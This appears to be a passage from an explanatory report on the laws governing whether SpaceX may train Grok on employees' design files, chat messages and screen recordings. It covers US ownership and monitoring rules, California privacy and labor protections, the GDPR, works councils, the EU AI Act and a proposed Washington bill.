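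The two disputes also suggest that SpaceX employees may get more by asking for limits on the training than by asking Musk to cancel it. Spirit's union accepted the sale and asked for limits, and it got much of what it wanted. The petitioners at Meta asked for the programme to end, and Meta conceded little until the leak. This is only one case of each, and the union had a court's backing. But Musk could exclude personnel files and private messages, and let an outsider check the result, without giving up the engineering data he announced in July. Employees would have to win those limits before training starts, because a pause like Meta's would not remove what Grok had already learned.

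## What the law lets employers do with records of work

United States law does little to limit what SpaceX can do with its employees' work. The company could probably train Grok on most of an American engineer's designs and test reports without asking her, because it owns them. Messages and screen recordings are legally harder to use because they contain personal information, which a company isn't always entitled to use even when it owns the document. Employees have little protection in most states, more in California and the most in Europe.

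Suppose an engineer at SpaceX's site in Hawthorne, California, produces three records in one day. She edits the design file for a bracket that holds a Starlink dish. She tells a colleague over chat that she will miss Thursday's test because of a hospital appointment. Software like Meta's records her screen while she is working on the bracket, filling in a health insurance claim and joining a video call.

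### Who owns the work

Under US copyright law, the employer counts as the author of anything an employee creates as part of her job. The rule applies automatically, so SpaceX doesn't need her signature to copy the design file, change it or license it to the AI unit. Under patent law, an invention first belongs to the person who made it, but engineers normally sign contracts that assign their inventions to the employer. California lets employees keep inventions they make entirely on their own time and without company equipment or secrets, unless these relate to the employer's business or result from their work for it, so the exception doesn't cover a bracket designed at work.

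Copyright doesn't protect bare facts, such as the temperature at which a seal fails, but a company can protect them as trade secrets, which employees may not take to a rival. Courts usually let an engineer who leaves use her general skill and experience elsewhere. Musk wants Grok to learn much the same skill from the company's files, and her freedom to use it doesn't give her a right to stop that.

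SpaceX probably owns most of her chat messages too. She might own the copyright in the one about the hospital, since it has little to do with her job, but a single plain sentence is probably too short for copyright to protect. Freelance consultants, unlike employees, usually keep the copyright in their reports unless a written agreement transfers it, so SpaceX would have to check old contracts before using the reports.

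### Monitoring on company systems

The main federal law on workplace monitoring is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. It forbids intercepting messages in transit unless one party to the message has consented. Employers usually obtain that consent through a computer policy that staff accept when they join. The act also forbids unauthorised access to stored messages, but exempts the provider of the messaging service. A company that runs its own chat system can therefore generally read its staff's messages there, and the act has no separate rule about training an AI model on them.

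Connecticut, Delaware and New York have for years required employers to tell staff about monitoring. New York employers must give new staff written notice that the company may monitor their email, calls and internet use, and must get a written or electronic acknowledgement. These laws don't require employers to get permission, so an employee who objects can only refuse to sign or find another job. SpaceX's largest sites are in California, Texas, Florida and Washington, where these three laws don't apply.

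If the software records the sound of a video call, the rules on consent depend on the state. California, Florida and Washington generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording, while Texas requires only one person's consent. A notice at the start of the call may be enough, since people who stay on after it have arguably agreed. Screenshots without sound probably wouldn't require this consent.

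ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026) reports that university researchers found some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. If SpaceX hired a software supplier to record screens, staff would need to know what the supplier could keep.

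### What California's privacy law adds

More than 20 states have passed general privacy laws modelled on a bill first introduced in Washington in 2019, according to Kaste (2026), in *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*. Washington itself has not passed one. These laws would be little help to SpaceX's staff, because most of them, including Texas's, protect people as consumers but exclude them as employees.

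California is the main exception. Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has given California residents who work for large companies the same rights as customers. They can ask what personal information the company holds, have some of it deleted, correct mistakes and limit some uses of sensitive information. The company may not punish them for asking. These rights cover information about a person, not everything she produces, so they affect the engineer's three records differently.

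| Record | Right to know | Right to delete | Right to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design file** | Her name and editing history, but not the trade secrets in the drawing | Perhaps her name, but not the bracket's dimensions | Nothing sensitive to limit |
| **Chat message** | A copy, if she sent it in 2022 or later | Possible, unless an exception applies | Possible, because it concerns her health |
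| **Screen recording** | What it shows about her, subject to other people's privacy | Possible, especially for the insurance claim | Possible for the insurance claim |

SpaceX would have arguments against several of these requests. A company can refuse to delete information that it needs for internal uses an employee would reasonably expect. The right to limit the use of sensitive information doesn't apply when the company isn't trying to infer anything about the person from it. SpaceX could say that it wants Grok to learn engineering from the records and isn't trying to find out which employees are ill.

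An employee's best argument is probably that California's regulations limit how a company can use personal information without consent. The use must be one that people would reasonably expect, or serve another disclosed purpose compatible with the reason the company collected the information. Using the hospital message to rearrange Thursday's test would easily qualify, but training a commercial model on it might not. SpaceX could issue a new privacy notice that mentions AI training. That would strengthen its case for using later messages, but it is hard to see how a notice in 2026 could change what someone expected when she wrote a message in 2015. It is unsettled how regulators would apply this rule to staff messages.

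Since January 2025, California's definition of personal information has included information held in an AI system that can output it. If Grok could repeat the hospital message, the engineer could argue that her right to delete covers the model as well as the chat archive. SpaceX would struggle to remove the message from a trained model, so it has good reason to filter messages before training.

The engineer usually couldn't sue over any of this. The law lets individuals sue over certain data breaches and leaves most other violations to the state's attorney general and privacy agency. The agency does act on employment cases. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to tell job applicants about their privacy rights. That is a very small sum for a company as large as SpaceX, but an order to change its practices could matter more.

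### Protection for staff who object together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers in the United States. It protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) investigates complaints and can prosecute the employer at no cost to the worker. The act protects petitions like the one at Meta, since software that records people as they work is a working condition.

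The board has recently reduced this protection somewhat. Its Republican majority dropped tests that had given workers leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. An employee who swore at a manager while arguing about recordings would now be easier to dismiss, though signing a polite petition should still be safe.

SpaceX's rocket engineers can no longer rely on this board because of a dispute that began with an open letter in 2022. In the letter, employees called Musk's public behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment" and asked SpaceX to enforce its conduct rules for everyone. In January 2024 an NLRB official issued a complaint alleging that the company had illegally dismissed eight employees over the letter. SpaceX sued the board the next day, arguing that the board's structure was unconstitutional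 because the law restricted the president's power to remove its members and judges. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept the board from pursuing the case while the lawsuit continued.

SpaceX also argued that it fell under a different law, the Railway Labor Act of 1926, which covers railways and airlines. Another agency, the National Mediation Board, administers that law. SpaceX said it was a carrier too because it flies people and cargo for paying customers. The dismissed employees disagreed. In January 2026 the mediation board sided with SpaceX, reasoning in part that rockets travel through the air on their way to space. The following month the NLRB dropped its case without deciding whether the dismissals were legal, saying it had no authority over the company.

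The Railway Labor Act therefore covers SpaceX, unless a court or one of the boards changes course. It protects employees who organise a union, but it lacks the National Labor Relations Act's broad protection for employees who complain together. The mediation board also doesn't prosecute employers for illegal dismissals, so a dismissed engineer would have to hire a lawyer and sue. Forming a union is harder too, because it must represent everyone in the same kind of job across the company and needs signed cards from at least half of them to get an election. Engineers at Hawthorne couldn't organise on their own, though they might be able to under the National Labor Relations Act.

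The NLRB may still cover the AI unit's staff. A company owned by a carrier falls under the Railway Labor Act only if its employees do work that carriers' employees traditionally do, and developing a language model is hardly that. If the NLRB does cover them, the people who train Grok have better legal protection when they object than the engineers whose work Grok would learn from. SpaceX could argue that the unit is now too closely tied to the rest of the company to treat separately, and that argument would get stronger as SpaceX merges the two workforces.

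Other laws can still help dismissed employees. In November 2026, SpaceX lost an attempt to move a harassment case by dismissed workers into arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial (Santiago, 2026, *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*). The workers had called the chief executive's tweets sexual harassment before they lost their jobs, so they are probably from the open-letter group. Since 2022, federal law has let people who allege sexual harassment refuse arbitration they had agreed to in advance. An engineer dismissed for objecting to AI training would not have that right, but in California she might have a different claim, because the state forbids employers to dismiss people for disclosing working conditions.

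A SpaceX engineer who wants to object would probably be safest getting legal advice first, then objecting with colleagues as part of an effort to form a union. Those are demanding steps for someone who only wants her messages left out of Grok.

### Why consent rarely works in Europe

The EU's GDPR protects staff of SpaceX's European subsidiaries. It doesn't generally protect an engineer in California, but it could apply to an American archive that includes messages from European colleagues. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, whoever owns the document. Consent is one such basis, but only if people give it freely.

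European regulators think an employee is unlikely to be able to consent freely to an employer's request, because she may fear the consequences of refusing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives an example of valid consent in its guidelines. A film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day, without being penalised. SpaceX could do the same for screen recordings by asking for volunteers and not penalising anyone who declines. It couldn't treat a clause in the employment contract, or silence after an all-staff meeting, as consent.

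A company is therefore more likely to rely on "legitimate interests", a basis that doesn't require consent. The board explained how this basis applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Their reasonable expectations are an important part of the last test.

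A colleague at a German subsidiary might produce the same three records as the engineer in Hawthorne. The design file should easily pass the legitimate interests test once SpaceX removes his name, because almost nothing else in it concerns him. The screen recording would be harder to justify as necessary, since SpaceX could pay volunteers to demonstrate the same tasks. The hospital message would probably fail, because the GDPR requires more than legitimate interests for health data. SpaceX would also need an exception such as explicit consent, which again raises the question of whether an employee can refuse.

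The opinion lists steps that can tip the balance in a company's favour, including replacing names with codes, letting people opt out without giving a reason, and waiting between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to object. SpaceX could take all of these measures for its staff.

Grok's training has already led to a legal dispute over users' data. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court over the use of European users' public X posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected over the previous three months. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. A month later a German court refused to stop Meta from training its AI on adults' public posts. That decision helps SpaceX less than it might seem, because Meta's users had chosen to publish their posts and could opt out, whereas an employee who writes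 to one colleague has not published the message.

If a company trains a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, order it to delete the data or, in serious cases, order it to delete the model. Under the opinion, however, a developer may still be able to use the model lawfully afterwards if nobody can realistically extract personal data from it. Regulators would want evidence, such as tests in which researchers try to extract the data.

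The rules may become easier for developers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. Companies would have to pass the usual balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object. Employees could therefore refuse more easily, but only if the company told them in time to object.

#### Works councils

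In much of Europe, employees can also bargain over monitoring through works councils, which they elect to represent them at their company. A German works council has a say over any technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If it doesn't agree, the employer has to take the matter to a conciliation committee. Software that records screens clearly falls under this rule, but training on old design files might not. A council exists only if employees have set one up, and a small subsidiary may not have one.

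French staff representatives have a right to be consulted about new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend its new AI tools because it had begun using them before the consultation was over. In the United States, such consultation depends on the employer. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker told ABC News that many employers that use surveillance tools do so openly and let employee boards review the tools, but no American law gives those boards the powers of a German works council.

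A works council can't sign away employees' privacy rights. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2024 that agreements between employers and works councils must still meet the GDPR's ordinary standards. In that case, a German company had sent staff records to its American parent to test new personnel software. The records included salaries, home addresses and tax numbers, which the company's agreement with its works council didn't mention. The employee who sued eventually won €200. Unless many people claim together, sums like that are unlikely to influence a company the size of SpaceX as much as a regulator's order would.

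### The EU's duty to publish a training summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking it since August 2026. The summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, use their rights. The act also takes developers' trade secrets into account, so the summary must cover every kind of source but need not give technical detail.

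Employees get very little from this. The official form has no separate section for data about the developer's own staff. That data would go under "other sources", where a short description is enough. On the form, developers need to name private third-party datasets only if these are publicly known, and SpaceXAI answered "Not applicable" for Grok 4.6.

An employee who wants to know about her own messages would do better to request her data under the GDPR or California's privacy law. The company would have to answer her about that data, although it might still resist confirming whether a particular message was used to train a particular model.

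### Washington's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act

Lawmakers in Washington state, where SpaceX makes Starlink satellites, are preparing a bill called the Worker Data Privacy Act. It would stop employers from using work emails and chat messages to train their own or other companies' AI models, according to Wilkins, who cites a report in The Seattle Times. It would also ban the sale of records with the names removed, so the safeguards in the Spirit sale would not have been enough.

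The bill's sponsor, Representative Mary Fosse, said that state law lets employers treat staff messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". EPIC's *Companies are selling worker data to train AI* gives a further argument against such sales. The group told the court in the Spirit case that if employers can sell worker data, they will want to "collect as much data as possible and store it indefinitely". This is a good argument because it applies to healthy companies as well as bankrupt ones. Storing old messages costs money, but a company now has a reason to keep them because it may be able to sell them.

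The bill's effect on SpaceX depends largely on whether it covers an employer's own models. Wilkins writes that it does, but in the same article also summarizes the bill as a limit on "selling or transferring" data. A ban on sales alone would mostly not affect Musk's plan, but a ban on transfers might apply to it because SpacexAI LLC is legally a separate company from SpaceX, unless the final text exempts transfers within a corporate group.

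Wilkins quoted no employers, but they would probably raise some objections. Companies train spam filters, fraud detectors and internal search tools on staff messages, and a broad ban on training could make these unlawful too. Employers could also argue that there is little reason to ban the use of records that no longer identify anyone. Lawmakers could meet the first objection by exempting security and internal tools. They could answer the second by showing that a few ordinary facts can easily identify a person, though this argument is weaker for records such as vibration logs.

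A message from an engineer in Redmond, Washington, to one in Hawthorne, California, may be subject to both states' rules. SpaceX would have to sort its archive by where people worked, or apply the strictest rule to everyone.

Fosse was also among the sponsors of an earlier bill to regulate employers' use of worker data, Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1672* (2025). It defined terms such as biometric data and the output of automated decision systems. The bill failed to leave the House in 2025, and lawmakers reintroduced it in 2026, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington Advances Bills Regulating Employer Use of AI and Electronic Monitoring*. The new bill may do better because it addresses a narrower problem and follows a well-publicised case.

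### Other new laws on AI at work

California has gone further than most states in regulating AI at work, but its newest laws deal with how employers use AI on their staff. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several on 30 September 2026, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). They ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone, ban the use of biometric data to predict workers' emotions, and require written notice to workers if AI is responsible for mass layoffs.

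The details come from Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, which describes the bills before Newsom signed them. An employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system's output. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person has to corroborate the result, and the employee can ask which of her data the employer used. These rules wouldn't stop SpaceX from training Grok on its engineers' work, but they would matter if it ever used Grok to assess those engineers.

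The ban on emotion tools might not apply to SpaceX. It exempts industries subject to federal law or contracts and some employers that develop aircraft, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). It also seems to cover tools that an employer uses on its staff, not recordings of staff used to build them. The AI unit's Skippy project, which recorded employees' faces to help Grok read expressions, would therefore probably still be legal if the employees agreed.

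Congress has not filled the gap. Senators introduced the Stop Spying Bosses Act in 2023, which would have made employers disclose their monitoring and restricted what they could collect, but it did not pass. Of these proposals, the Washington bill comes closest to addressing the plan Musk described. The state's legislature next meets in January 2027, and most new laws there take effect about 90 days after the session ends. The bill would therefore probably take effect in July 2027, months after the end of 2026, when Musk has promised Grok 5 will be out.
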